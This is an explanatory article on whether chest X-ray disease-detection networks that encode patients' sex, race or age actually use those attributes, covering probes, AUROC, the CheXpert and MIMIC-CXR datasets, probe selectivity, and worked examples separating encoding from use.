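# Whether a model that encodes sex, race or age uses them in its predictions

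## How a disease-detection network works and what is in dispute

A chest X-ray classifier is a neural network that takes a radiograph as input and returns, for each of several conditions, a number between zero and one expressing how likely the condition is. Developers train such networks on images paired with disease labels, without supplying the patient's sex, race or age. Even so, a second, much simpler program can use the numbers the network computes on the way to its answer to tell men from women and, well above chance, Black patients from White or Asian ones. Race attracted most of the attention because radiologists had generally thought it impossible to read from an X-ray until *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging* (Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues, 2022) showed that networks trained to identify race do so with high accuracy.

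Sex, race and age are sensitive attributes, patient characteristics on which unjustified differences in treatment are a concern. Researchers disagree about whether finding one of them inside a disease model shows that the model's diagnoses depend on it. If they do, two patients with the same lungs may receive different scores because they differ in race. Petersen, Ferrante and colleagues (2023), in *Are demographically invariant models and representations in medical imaging fair?*, also warn that a model may exploit a spurious association between a group and a disease that does not hold outside its training data. If the diagnoses do not depend on the attribute, removing it from the model addresses a problem that does not exist and may reduce accuracy.

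### From image to disease score

Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models*, divide the network into two parts. The backbone is the stack of layers that turns an image into a list of numbers, called the embedding. Irvin, Rajpurkar and colleagues (2019), in *CheXpert*, tried several designs and settled on DenseNet-121. In this design, the image goes in at 320 by 320 pixels, or roughly 100,000 brightness values, and each layer transforms the output of the one before until 1,024 numbers remain. These numbers are unlabelled, and none is reserved for heart size or race, so nobody can simply look up whether the embedding contains a given fact about the patient.

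The second part, the prediction head, turns the embedding into a disease score. In the simplest and commonest case it multiplies each number in the embedding by a weight, sums the products and adds a constant:

s = w·z + b

Here z is the embedding, w is a list of weights of the same length, b is the constant and s is the score. A fixed function called the sigmoid, p = 1/(1 + e^(−s)), then converts the score to a number between zero and one. Suppose an embedding had only three entries, z = (2, 0.5, −1), and the head had weights w = (0.8, −0.4, 0.1) and constant b = −1. The score would be 1.6 − 0.2 − 0.1 − 1 = 0.3, and the output would be about 0.57. A network for 14 conditions has 14 such lists of weights, all applied to the same embedding.

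Neither part receives the patient's group as an input. The image affects the score s only through z, so race can affect s only by shifting z in a way that, given the weights in w, changes s.

During training, an algorithm compares the network's output with the disease label for each image and adjusts the weights to reduce the difference. Irvin and colleagues adjusted the whole network this way. A newer approach is to take a foundation model, which is a backbone already trained on a very large collection of images, freeze it, and train only a head on top. Askari and Golnari (2026), in *Demographic Encoding is Not Exposure*, did this with three backbones, one of them built for everyday photographs rather than medical images. Some of their heads were small networks with a hidden layer, and for these the formula above describes only the final step. When the backbone is frozen, the disease labels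 affect only the head's weights and not what the embedding contains.

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on the embedding to predict an attribute such as sex instead of a disease. They freeze the backbone during this training and do not use the disease head, so the probe's accuracy measures only what the embedding contains.

### Thresholds, error rates and AUROC

To turn a model's scores into decisions, somebody has to pick a threshold above which the model flags the patient. For example, a model might give four patients with pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs) scores of 0.9, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.3, and five patients without it scores of 0.5, 0.4, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1. With the threshold at 0.45, the model flags three of the four patients with effusion, a true positive rate of 0.75, and one of the five without it, a false positive rate of 0.20. Lowering the threshold to 0.25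 catches the fourth patient with effusion but doubles the false positive rate to 0.40.

The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) does not depend on a threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen positive case scores above a randomly chosen negative one. The nine patients form 20 sick–healthy pairs, and the sick patient has the higher output in 18 of them, so the AUROC is 0.90. Random scores would give 0.5 on average. For comparison, the DenseNet-121 models of Glocker and colleagues reached 0.87 and 0.90 for pleural effusion on the two datasets described below.

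Two groups can have the same AUROC but different error rates at the same threshold. If a second group of nine patients had the same outputs as those above, but each 0.1 higher, the ranking would not change and the AUROC would still be 0.90. But at the common threshold of 0.45, the model would flag two of the five healthy patients instead of one. Glocker and colleagues therefore reported both measures. They set one threshold per model, at the point where the false positive rate over all patients was 0.20, and compared the groups' error rates at that threshold.

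For the label "no finding", a positive output means that the X-ray looks clear, so a false positive is a sick patient whom the model classifies as healthy. Askari and Golnari use the false positive rate for this label to measure underdiagnosis.

### The two datasets

Most of the experiments use two public collections of American chest X-rays. CheXpert contains 224,316 radiographs of 65,240 patients, taken at Stanford Hospital between 2002 and 2017. MIMIC-CXR contains 377,110 images of 65,379 patients who came to the emergency department of Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston between 2011 and 2016 (Johnson, Pollard and colleagues, 2019, *MIMIC-CXR, a de-identified publicly available database*).

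The disease labels in both datasets come from the text of radiologists' reports. Irvin and colleagues wrote a rule-based program that searches the summary section of each report for phrases naming any of 14 observations: twelve pathologies, the presence of support devices such as tubes, and "no finding". It marks each observation as positive, negative or uncertain, or leaves it blank if the report does not mention it. For example, it marks "cannot exclude pneumothorax" as uncertain. Uncertain labels are common, and for consolidation, a filling of the air spaces in the lung, CheXpert has almost twice as many of them as positive ones. The program assigns "no finding" when it has marked no pathology as positive or uncertain.

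Johnson, Pollard and colleagues (2019), in *MIMIC-CXR-JPG, a large publicly available database of labeled chest radiographs*, ran the same program and a second one over the Boston reports, and checked the results against 687 reports that a radiologist had labeled by hand. They scored the phrase matching by F1, which combines the share of hits that are correct with the share of true mentions that the program catches, and has a maximum of 1. The score was 0.973 for pleural effusion and 0.531 for "No finding", although only 30 of the checked reports belonged in the latter category. The low score is a problem for measures of underdiagnosis, which rely on the "No finding" label. The Boston radiologists could also overlay the patient's demographics on the image while reading it, so a label may partly reflect what the radiologist knew about the patient as well as what the X-ray showed.

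Race labels come from separate files. For CheXpert, Stanford AIMI's *CheXpert Demo Data* supplies self-reported race, which the centre released in response to the work on race recognition. Askari and Golnari call its categories coarse and note that they fold Hispanic ethnicity into the racial groups. For MIMIC-CXR, researchers look the patient up in MIMIC-IV, a linked database of hospital records. Its combined race and ethnicity field has 33 distinct entries, according to *Assessing the effect of race on machine learning models predicting hospital admissions*. *Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reduced these to four groups and assigned each patient the known category that appeared most often across admissions.

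Glocker and colleagues describe race in both datasets as self-reported, but there is some reason for caution about the hospital records. *Standardization and accuracy of race and ethnicity data* recounts research in which clerks filled in race from a patient's surname or appearance. It also describes a comparison of patients admitted to two different hospitals, whose records of race usually agreed for Black and White patients but agreed poorly for everyone else. *Drop the shortcuts* raises a similar doubt about MIMIC-IV. The category can still be useful for studying discrimination. Gichoya and colleagues define race as a social, political and legal construct, and argue that self-report is a strong proxy for it. But a probe for race learns to predict the recorded category, including any errors in the records.

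Disease labels are also unevenly spread across the groups. In the sample that Glocker and colleagues drew from MIMIC-CXR, 27% of scans from White patients are labeled with pleural effusion, compared with 16% of scans from Black patients. The Black patients were also a few years younger on average. Age is therefore a correlate of race here, meaning a feature that varies with race but is distinct from it, and it may explain some of the difference in effusion.

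### The step from encoding to use

An attribute is encoded if a stated kind of probe predicts it from the embedding z better than chance. A model uses the attribute if changing the attribute information in z, with the rest held fixed, would change the disease score. A subgroup gap is a difference between groups of patients in a stated performance measure, such as the false positive rate at a common threshold. Encoding depends only on z, use also depends on the weights in the head, and a subgroup gap depends on both of these as well as the labels and the patients in the test set.

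Use need not be unfair. Breast cancer is far more common in women than in men, and Petersen and colleagues point out that a classifier which predicted it equally often in both would be a bad one. The dispute here is about the prior, factual matter of whether use occurs, and in particular whether encoding is enough to establish it. Few authors write out the reasoning that would take one from the first to the second. Spelled out, it has three premises:

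1. A probe can read the attribute from the embedding.
2. The prediction head has access to everything in the embedding.
3. Training favours any information that correlates with the label, because such information reduces the error.

Therefore the attribute drives the model's predictions.

The figures for pleural effusion show why people find this plausible. If race were a model's only input, lowering the effusion score for Black patients would reduce its errors on MIMIC-CXR. Race would then be a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in the training data without being evidence of the disease. But the model also receives an image of the lungs, and much of the disagreement is about how much difference the image makes.

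Several papers make some version of the inference from encoding to use. Gichoya and colleagues combined their own result with earlier reports of unequal accuracy and concluded that models "appear to make use of this capability" to produce different health outcomes by race. *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness* (2026) treats accurate race prediction as a sign that models may be relying on demographic signals instead of medically meaningful ones. Kim and colleagues describe the fairness literature as organised around an implicit chain in which the model encodes the attribute, the encoded attribute biases the prediction, and the biased prediction produces subgroup gaps. They add that the first link had received little direct testing. Glocker and colleagues reject the inference, arguing that a successful probe is a necessary but not sufficient condition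 for use.

Premise 1 rests on probes, and it is hard to know what a successful probe shows. To investigate this, Glocker and colleagues ran the same probes on a backbone that had not been trained on medical images and on another with random weights. Premise 2 is true by construction, because a head of the form w·z + b assigns a weight to every entry in the embedding. How much the encoded attribute affects the prediction depends on those weights, and so on whether the attribute and the disease shift the embedding in similar directions. The same group examined this by mapping the embedding's main directions of variation.

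Premise 3 is partly a claim about the data. Kim and colleagues measured how strongly each of 24 patient attributes, including sex, race and heart failure, is associated with each of 10 X-ray findings, and compared this with how much each attribute contributed to prediction. Tests at a second hospital are also relevant, since a shortcut that worked on the training data may fail on patients from elsewhere.

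Researchers can also test the conclusion directly, whether or not they accept the premises, by removing the attribute information from the embedding and checking whether the predictions change. Kim and colleagues did this, as did Askari and Golnari, using a different method. Both studies used frozen backbones, where premise 3 can operate only through the head, so their evidence applies less directly to networks in which every layer learned from disease labels.

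Subgroup gaps are the last link in the chain that Kim and colleagues describe, but they are not among the premises. Many readers take them as grounds for suspecting that a model uses sex, race or age in its predictions. The relevant evidence comes from Glocker and colleagues, who measured the gaps twice, once on the original test patients and once on test sets resampled so that the racial groups matched in size, age and disease prevalence.

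## What a probe shows when it can read sex, race or age

The argument from encoding to use starts from the premise that a probe can read the attribute from the embedding. Whether it can depends on the layer that supplied the embedding, the kind of probe, and the patients in the dataset. An attribute is therefore encoded in a layer, relative to a family of probes and a dataset, if a probe from that family, trained on some of the patients, predicts the attribute for the others better than chance. These qualifications matter in practice, since researchers who probed chest X-ray disease models of the same DenseNet-121 design have reported AUROCs for race ranging from 0.64 to 0.86.

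### Probing step by step

The higher figure comes from *Reading Race* (Banerjee, Bhimireddy and colleagues, 2021), the preprint of the race-recognition study by Gichoya and colleagues. The researchers trained a DenseNet-121 to detect disease on MIMIC-CXR, removed its final classification layer and froze the remaining weights. The frozen network converted each X-ray into 1,024 numbers. They then trained a new layer to predict race from these numbers, using the training patients, and measured its accuracy on the test patients.

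The new layer has the same form as a simple disease head. For each racial group k it computes

q_k = v_k·z + c_k

where v_k is a list of 1,024 weights and c_k a constant. A standard function (softmax) turns the values of q into probabilities that sum to one. With three groups the probe has 3,075 adjustable numbers. AUROC compares only two classes, so researchers calculate it once per group, setting that group against all the others. Banerjee and colleagues obtained 0.86 for Black patients, 0.84 for White patients and 0.80 for Asian patients.

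Yang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Demographic Bias of Expert-Level Vision-Language Foundation Models in Medical Imaging*, ran a similar test on CheXzero, a foundation model trained on X-rays paired with their reports, without disease labels. They used 480 images from MIMIC-CXR, balanced by sex, age and race. A linear probe reached 0.92 for sex, 0.94 for identifying patients aged 18 to 40, and 0.78 for identifying Black patients. Three radiologists viewing the same images did fairly well on sex, much worse on age, and barely better than guessing on race.

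The 0.64 comes from *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness*, which also probed a DenseNet-121 trained for disease on MIMIC-CXR. This study used only frontal views, kept one image per patient, added Hispanic patients as a fourth group, and built a test set with 35 positive cases of each disease label from every group. The probe's AUROC was 0.639 on MIMIC-CXR and 0.623 on CheXpert. The study differs from the earlier experiment in too many ways to attribute the drop to any one of them, but the two results show that no single number gives the amount of race information in every DenseNet-121 disease model.

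### How much race information the images contain

An embedding cannot hold more information about race than the image it came from. To find out how much the images hold, Gichoya and colleagues trained whole networks, every layer included, to predict race. They used nine datasets. One was a private collection of 227,872 chest X-rays from Emory, where 47% of the patients were Black, against 17% in MIMIC-CXR and 5% in CheXpert. Their AUROCs for telling Black patients from others were:

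| Imaging type | Tested on the same source | Tested on other sources |
|---|---|---|
| Chest X-ray | 0.98–0.99 | 0.96–0.98 |
| Chest CT, whole study | 0.96 | 0.87 and 0.90 |
| Neck X-ray | 0.91 | none |
| Hand X-ray | 0.87 | none |
| Mammogram, whole study | 0.81 | none |

They then degraded the chest X-rays to see what information the networks needed. Accuracy stayed above 0.95 down to a resolution of 160 by 160 pixels, and was still better than chance at 4 by 4. Adding noise cut the AUROC to between 0.74 and 0.80, and blurring cut it to between 0.64 and 0.72. They also used high-pass filtering, which removes broad shapes and leaves fine texture. Networks trained on the filtered images still performed well when the radiologists on the team could no longer tell that the images were X-rays.

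The signal was not confined to one part of the image either. Banerjee and colleagues divided each image into nine squares and trained networks to separate White patients from the rest. Blanking out any one square left the AUROC at 0.90 or 0.91. Training on one square alone gave an AUROC from 0.60, for the bottom centre, to 0.88, for the top centre. They also tested whether bone density explained the signal, since Black patients have higher bone mineral density on average. After they clipped the brightest pixels, where bone shows up, the AUROC for Black patients was still about 0.95.

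The published study also tested whether known differences between the groups could explain the result. Body-mass index alone predicted race with an AUROC of 0.55. On the mammograms, breast density alone reached 0.54, and density combined with age reached 0.61. The disease labels reached at most 0.61. A model that combined age, sex, disease and body build reached 0.65 on the Emory data, where the image networks scored above 0.95. The networks recognized race as well in X-rays labeled "no finding" as in the full dataset, which is good evidence that they do not need visible disease to do so.

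In one control in the published tables, the AUROC for Black patients fell to 0.75 after the model was trained on a dataset in which the racial groups had the same distribution of diseases. Matching usually shrinks a dataset, so the fall may come from having fewer images, from losing disease as a cue, or from both. The other controls are limited because each one replaces something visible in the image with a number from the patient's record. Body-mass index, for example, doesn't show where the soft tissue lies, as an X-ray does, so it could predict race poorly even if body build in the image predicted it well.

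Researchers trained the networks in these experiments to recognize race, so only the probe on the frozen disease model is evidence of what a disease model contains. That test appears in the 2021 preprint but not in the text or tables of the published article. Banerjee and colleagues had reasoned in advance that a successful probe would suggest the disease model had "implicitly learned to recognize racial information". When the probe succeeded, they concluded that such models are likely to pick up unintended cues to race and "incorporate these cues in their decision making", even where race is poorly correlated with the disease.

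Concluding that a disease model uses race because a probe can read it requires two inferences. The first is that training on disease taught the network about race. This is doubtful, because *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in image-based models for disease detection*, the 2021 preprint of a 2023 article by Glocker, Jones and colleagues, reports that probes worked equally well on a backbone trained only on everyday photographs. The second is that the disease head uses the information, which a probe cannot test because it bypasses that head.

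### What the probe may be reading

A probe for race learns whatever separates the racial groups in its training data. It can succeed on a correlate just as well as on anything more closely tied to race. How far a correlate can take it is easy to calculate. Suppose a feature, such as a particular type of scanner, occurs in a fraction f_A of images from one group and f_B of images from another. A probe that detects the feature perfectly and nothing else has an AUROC of

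0.5 + (f_A − f_B)/2

If 64% of one group and 36% of the other had the feature, the AUROC would be 0.64, the level of the weakest race probe above. To reach 0.98, the feature would have to occur in almost everyone in one group and almost nobody in the other. No plausible scanner setting or illness differs that much between groups, so the networks that Gichoya and colleagues trained must have combined many cues or found something that correlates closely with race. A probe could reach 0.64, or even 0.78, using a feature that differs much less between the groups.

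Duffy, Clarke and colleagues (2022), in *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging*, showed the mechanism in echocardiograms, which are ultrasound videos of the heart. They too trained networks directly on the attributes instead of probing a disease model. A network trained on about 100,000 Stanford videos recognised sex with an AUROC of 0.85 at a second hospital, Cedars-Sinai in Los Angeles, but race with AUROCs of only 0.63 to 0.71.

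They then built training sets of equal size in which sex and race were correlated to varying degrees. At 80% bias, 80% of the White patients were men and 80% of the non-White patients were women. With the sexes balanced, the network told White from non-White patients with an AUROC of 0.57. As the bias approached 100%, this rose towards 0.84, about how well the network could recognise sex itself. When race was correlated with age instead, the AUROC rose towards 0.85. Changing the racial mix had almost no effect on how well the network recognised sex (AUROC 0.81 to 0.83) or age (0.80 to 0.84). Sex and age seem to have their own signals in the heart, and the AUROC for race depends heavily on who is in the dataset.

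Differences in illness can also help a model predict race. At Cedars-Sinai, 41% of the records for Black patients and 25% of those for White patients listed chronic kidney disease. By the formula above, that diagnosis alone gives an AUROC of 0.58. Duffy and colleagues gave a simple model a full list of such conditions and no images, and it separated White from non-White patients with an AUROC of 0.62, about the same as their video networks trained at the same hospital.

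This does not carry straight over to chest X-rays. When Gichoya and colleagues predicted race from age, sex, disease and body build together, they scored 0.65 at most, and their image networks did far better. If race recognition in chest X-rays also relies on correlates, there must be others, and the obvious candidate is how the image was taken. *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods* cites a 2024 study by Lotter, which found that technical recording parameters, such as the patient's position relative to the beam, contribute heavily to race recognition, and it left side views out of its own experiments for that reason. *RadDiff* (2026), which describes in words how two sets of radiology images differ, also attributes race prediction from chest X-rays largely to non-biological confounders.

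Gichoya and colleagues replied that within each dataset, MIMIC-CXR and CheXpert, everyone had their X-ray at the same hospital by the same processes, "presumably independently of race", and that race recognition held up when they trained on images from a single type of equipment. This is evidence against explaining race recognition by differences between hospitals or scanner models, but weaker evidence against explaining it by settings that vary from patient to patient on one machine. For example, a patient too ill to stand has the X-ray taken in bed, from the front, so if illness differs between groups, the view does too.

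*The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness* tested whether cropping images to the lungs removes such cues. Cropping barely changed race prediction on the Boston images (an AUROC of 0.641, against 0.639 without cropping). On the Stanford images, it lowered race prediction from 0.623 to 0.593 and barely affected disease detection. Blacking out everything beyond the lungs and a margin around them lowered race prediction further, to 0.566, but made disease detection less accurate. The study interprets these drops as reduced encoding of race. They could also mean that a probe trained on Boston images transfers less well to Stanford images once they are cropped. If so, a new probe trained on Stanford patients might recover some of the loss.

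In brain MRI, models predict sex and race better from anatomy than from image contrast. Avci, Achara and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Sources of Demographic Predictability in Brain MRI*, used existing networks to split each scan into two representations. One keeps the shape of the brain and suppresses the effect of scanner settings, while the other keeps the image contrast that the settings produce. They trained separate models on each representation and on the original scans, and scored them by balanced accuracy, which averages the share of correct answers in each group. With two groups, chance is 0.5. Across three datasets combined, the models trained on shape scored 0.96 for sex and 0.93 for race, about the same as those trained on the original scans. The models trained on contrast scored 0.78 and 0.68.

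The difference grew when they trained on one dataset and tested on another. Race prediction from shape stayed between 0.82 and 0.99, while prediction from contrast fell to or near chance in most pairings, as expected if settings are linked to race only through who happened to go to which scanner in each dataset. One of the datasets has only 84 Black participants, so these results call for some caution. The separation of shape from contrast is also imperfect, since a probe on the shape representation still picked the right scanner and protocol cluster out of 15 in 42.5% of cases, compared with 6.7% by guessing.

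The check on the contrast representation is this literature's clearest warning that a probe can predict anatomy from data that contains none. A probe explained about 80% of the variation in the volume inside the skull, which looks like a sign that the contrast representation contains anatomical information. But a probe on an embedding made only from the scanner's settings file, with no access to the image, explained 74%. The settings predicted skull volume because different sites scanned different populations.

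Networks can extract information from an X-ray that does not describe the body. In *Algorithms Trained on Normal Chest X-Rays Can Predict Health Insurance Types*, Chen, Abulibdeh and colleagues (2026) predicted patients' type of insurance from normal X-rays with an AUROC of about 0.70 on MIMIC-CXR and 0.68 on CheXpert. Age, race and sex seemed unlikely to explain the result, and the signal remained when they trained on a single racial group. They suggest that it comes from traces of the equipment, the clinical setting or the route by which the patient reached care. Insurance is a strong proxy for socioeconomic status, and whatever reveals insurance type could also help a probe predict race where the two are correlated.

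### How much of the accuracy is due to the probe

Besides the doubt about which signal in the embedding the probe found, there is doubt about how much the probe learned itself. If an embedding preserves the whole image, a large enough probe with enough data could learn race recognition from scratch and approach the 0.98 of a network trained on pixels. Its accuracy would then be very little evidence of how the backbone had organised the information.

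Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, found a way to measure this in language models. They trained probes to predict a word's part of speech, from a set of 45 tags, using the list of numbers that the network ELMo produces for each word in a sentence. For comparison, they made up a control task in which each distinct word is randomly given one of the 45 tags and keeps it wherever it appears, so "table" might always count as an adverb. No language model has learned these assignments, so a probe can get them right only by recognising the word and memorising its tag. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

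A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real tags and 71.2% on the random ones, for a selectivity of 26.0. A probe with a hidden layer of 1,000 units scored 97.3% and 92.8%, for a selectivity of 4.5. The two probes were about equally accurate on the real tags, but the second learned the random tags almost as well. Cutting its hidden layer to 10 units raised selectivity to 16.6 and lowered accuracy by 0.1 points. Training on fewer sentences also raised selectivity, because memorising thousands of arbitrary tags takes more examples than learning a general pattern. Accuracy and selectivity can rank layers differently. ELMo's first layer had higher accuracy than its second, 97.2% to 96.6%, but lower selectivity, 26.0 to 31.4.

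Control tasks have critics. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) agrees that probes need controlled baselines but objects that fixed random tags create a trivial task, which is unlike real language and is best solved by pure memorisation. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) describes a probe that scored 74.48% on random tags and so looked like the least selective of those compared, although other tests had pointed the opposite way. A probe may succeed on the control task partly because the representation itself makes words easy to recognise. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) proposes a different measure, the number of bits needed to transmit the labels to someone who already has the embeddings. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, still presents selectivity as the check on probe accuracy.

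The method needs some adapting for X-rays. The same words appear in the training and test sets, so a probe can score well by memorising each word's tag. Patients should not appear in both sets. If each patient is given a random race and the test set contains only new patients, the probe's AUROC will be about 0.5 however large the probe is, so the control is uninformative. The control is useful when a patient's scans have been split between the two sets by mistake. The sample that Glocker and colleagues took from CheXpert has about three scans per patient, and they kept all of a patient's scans in the same set so that a probe could not identify the patient and reuse a memorised label.

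A more useful control would hold the correlates fixed. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) does this for language models, where a probe might detect only how far along a chain of reasoning an internal state came from. One of its controls shuffles the true labels among states at the same position, trains a second probe on the shuffled labels, and subtracts that probe's AUROC from the real one's. All 50 probes in the main analysis had a higher AUROC than this control, by 0.26 to 0.28 on average in the two models studied. For chest X-rays, the equivalent would be to shuffle race among patients who had the same view on the same scanner. Any AUROC the real probe gained over its control would then have to come from something other than view and scanner.

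Probe results depend on sample size. A linear probe with 1,024 inputs can almost always fit any two-way labelling of up to 1,025 patients perfectly, even a random one, so its accuracy on the training patients is uninformative unless there are many more than 1,025 of them. A probe trained on too few patients can also fail on new patients when a larger sample would have let it succeed. Gichoya and colleagues discuss an earlier study by Jabbour and colleagues that retrained only the last layers of a chest X-ray network, on a dataset of 1,296 images, and reached an AUROC of 0.66 (confidence interval 0.54 to 0.79) for the attribute at issue. That interval is compatible with a trace of information or with as much as Yang and colleagues found. Their own interval for Black patients, 0.77 to 0.78, looks too narrow, because a test set of 480 images would ordinarily give one several times as wide.

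### Why a failed linear probe does not show absence

A failed linear probe does not rule out that a model uses sex, race or age in its predictions. Glocker and colleagues compare probing to a diagnostic test with 100% sensitivity but unknown specificity, so that a positive result proves little about use and a negative one rules it out. Linear probes are less sensitive than that, as a small example shows.

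Suppose an embedding has two entries. Half the men have z = (1, 1) and half have (−1, −1), while half the women have (1, −1) and half have (−1, 1). The product of the two entries distinguishes the sexes perfectly, since it is 1 for every man and −1 for every woman. But a linear probe can only compute a weighted sum of the entries. Whatever the weights, half the men get some score and the other half get its negative. The same is true of the women, so the AUROC is exactly 0.5. A probe with a small hidden layer would separate the groups without error.

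A linear disease head can still be affected by information hidden in this way. If the head's weights are (1, 1), men score 2 or −2 and every woman scores 0. With the threshold at 1, the model flags half the men and none of the women. Changing the sign of one entry turns a man's embedding into a woman's and changes the score, so the head uses sex by the definition adopted here, although no linear probe can detect sex in the embeddings. The example is artificial, and in real embeddings a strongly present attribute usually leaves some linear trace. But it shows that a linear probe at chance does not guarantee that the scores are independent of the attribute. Linear erasure does not guarantee this either, because it removes only what linear probes can find.

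The obvious remedy is a probe with hidden layers, but that brings back the problem of capacity. Hewitt and Liang faced this problem on a harder task, finding the word that each word in a sentence grammatically depends on. Their simplest probe, which multiplies pairs of embeddings together, scored 89.0%, and one with two hidden layers scored 93.9%. They concluded that the simpler probe could not extract some information about sentence structure. But the larger probe also scored 92.0% on the control task, so its selectivity was only 1.9, compared with 6.6 for the simpler one. Tuning the larger probe for selectivity raised that figure to 3.0 and lowered its accuracy to 92.8%, which was still higher than the simpler probe's best accuracy of 91.0%.

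A negative result is most informative when several kinds of probe fail to find the attribute, each trained on enough patients that it could have succeeded. Even then, the result applies only to the layer the researchers probed. An attribute that no probe finds in the final embedding may still be readable a few layers earlier, and it may have influenced the values in that embedding.

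## Why an attribute can be encoded and not used

A disease model uses an attribute if altering how that attribute is encoded in an embedding would change the model's score. The altered embedding may be one that no patient has ever produced. A probe describes only the embeddings of real patients, so even a perfect probe cannot test whether the score would change.

The counterfactual in this definition changes only the model's information about the attribute, and leaves its information about disease, age and everything else as it was. It does not change the patient's history. Someone born into a different racial group might have grown up elsewhere, seen other doctors and had other illnesses, and a good model should respond to any effect this had on the lungs. *Unlawful Proxy Discrimination* (2024), a legal framework for challenging algorithms, describes a broader definition that includes such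 effects of one variable on others.

Datta, Fredrikson and colleagues (2017), in *Use Privacy in Data-Driven Systems*, worked out a formal version for programs that might draw on protected information. They require that some intermediate result in the program be strongly associated with the protected information, and also that this result influence the output. In a program f(x, y), the quantity x is influential if there are values x₁, x₂ and y for which

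f(x₁, y) ≠ f(x₂, y)

The value of y is the same on both sides, which is how the definition holds the rest fixed.

Datta and colleagues require influence, not just association, because association is too easy to find. Given enough inputs, one can expect to predict any protected characteristic from them, so a ban on association alone would rule out most machine-learning models. In their example, a retailer could infer from purchase records which customers are pregnant. Suppose it advertises to everyone who bought one product typical of pregnant customers and another typical of customers who are not pregnant. A probe on the purchase records would detect pregnancy, but the advertising rule is not correlated with it, and Datta and colleagues do not count this as use.

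The distinction between encoding a property and using it is now standard among interpretability researchers. *Understanding AI from the Inside* warns that later layers may never use a property that a probe can decode, and *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) makes the same point. *Representation in large language models* (2025) discusses Harding's proposed "Use Criterion", under which a model must use a property to count as representing it.

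### Three ways in which two tasks can be related

Glocker and colleagues use a drawing of coloured shapes to explain how a model can encode an attribute without using it. Each shape is a point with two features, x₁ and x₂. One task is to separate blue shapes from orange ones, and the other is to separate crosses from circles.

In the first case, the colour task depends only on feature x₁ and the shape task only on feature x₂. A model trained on colour needs only x₁, so a probe for shape would fail on it.

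In another case, the tasks share features but weight them differently. Telling the colours apart requires both x₁ and x₂, and telling the shapes apart requires a different combination of the two. A probe for shape would then be perfectly accurate on a model trained for colour, even though shape is irrelevant to colour.

In the remaining case, aligned outputs, colour and shape are so closely correlated that solving one task largely solves the other. A model trained on colour may well be using shape, and a probe for shape succeeds here too.

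A probe can be perfectly accurate with either shared features or aligned outputs, so its success does not show which is present. Glocker and colleagues consider a disease model potentially safe if it only shares features with race, but advise against using models with aligned outputs wherever race should play no part in the diagnosis.

A real embedding with 1,024 entries has room for features that the disease head doesn't use. So even in the first case, where the tasks rely on separate features, a probe will find x₂ if it remains in the embedding and the head gives it a weight of zero.

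### A worked example with two features

The case of shared features is easiest to see with numbers. Let d be +1 for a patient with the disease and −1 for one without it, and let a be +1 or −1 according to the patient's group. Suppose the backbone produces an embedding with two entries:

z₁ = d + a

z₂ = d − a

A disease head with weights (1, 1) adds the entries and gets 2d, so the attribute cancels out. A probe with weights (1, −1) subtracts them and gets 2a, which identifies the group without error. The last column of the table shows a head with slightly different weights, (1.2, 0.8).

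| d | a | Embedding | Head (1, 1) | Probe (1, −1) | Head (1.2, 0.8) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | (2, 0) | 2 | 2 | 2.4 |
| +1 | −1 | (0, 2) | 2 | −2 | 1.6 |
| −1 | +1 | (0, −2) | −2 | 2 | −1.6 |
| −1 | −1 | (−2, 0) | −2 | −2 | −2.4 |

The tilted head computes 2d + 0.4a, so it uses the attribute. After the sigmoid, its output for a sick patient is 0.92 in one group and 0.83 in the other. The disease AUROC is still 1, because every sick patient scores above every healthy one. With a threshold of 0 on the score before the sigmoid, the tilted head also makes no errors, but with a threshold of 1.8 it misses every sick patient in the group with a = −1.

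Datta and colleagues measure the influence of an intermediate result by replacing it with that of another randomly chosen person and recording how often the output changes. If the four kinds of patient are equally common, replacing a in this way changes none of the tilted head's decisions at a threshold of 0, and a quarter of them at 1.8. So the influence of a depends on the threshold the hospital sets.

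The embeddings are the same for both heads, so any probe, plot or statistic computed from the embeddings alone will give the same result whether a head uses the attribute or ignores it.

Checking the entries one at a time would also be misleading. Each entry alone separates the groups fairly well, with an AUROC of 0.875 (after reversing the sign of z₂), and the head (1, 1) gives weight to both. The attribute information has opposite signs in the two entries and cancels when the head adds them, but an auditor who checked each entry separately might conclude that it affects the output.

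The same reasoning applies to longer embeddings if the disease and the attribute each shift the embedding by a fixed amount. Write the embedding as

z = d·u + a·v + everything else

where u is the list of changes that go with the disease and v the list that goes with the attribute. A linear head with weights w then gives

s = (w·u)d + (w·v)a + everything else

and the amount of use is w·v. For the head (1, 1) this is 1 − 1 = 0, and for the tilted head it is 1.2 − 0.8 = 0.4.

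In this example v equals the probe's weights, but that is not true in general. Suppose z₁ = d + a as before, but z₂ = d. The head (0, 1) gives d and ignores the attribute. The probe (1, −1) gives a, so it still works perfectly. But testing for use by moving the embedding along the probe's weights would change z₂, and with it the disease information. The score would change, wrongly suggesting that the head uses the attribute. The correct test changes only z₁. *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (2024) raises this problem for language models, where earlier work had found that many methods of altering one property have large unintended effects on others.

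### Encoding where the task did not call for it

Whether real disease models resemble the head (1, 1) or the tilted one is an empirical matter. Glocker and colleagues began with what the backbone contains. They probed four versions of DenseNet-121 for race, and obtained these AUROCs on CheXpert for telling each group from the other two:

| What the backbone was trained on | White | Asian | Black |
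|---|---|---|---|
| Disease, all patients | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| Disease, White patients only | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| Everyday photographs (the ImageNet collection) | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.78 |
| Nothing (random weights) | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.67 |

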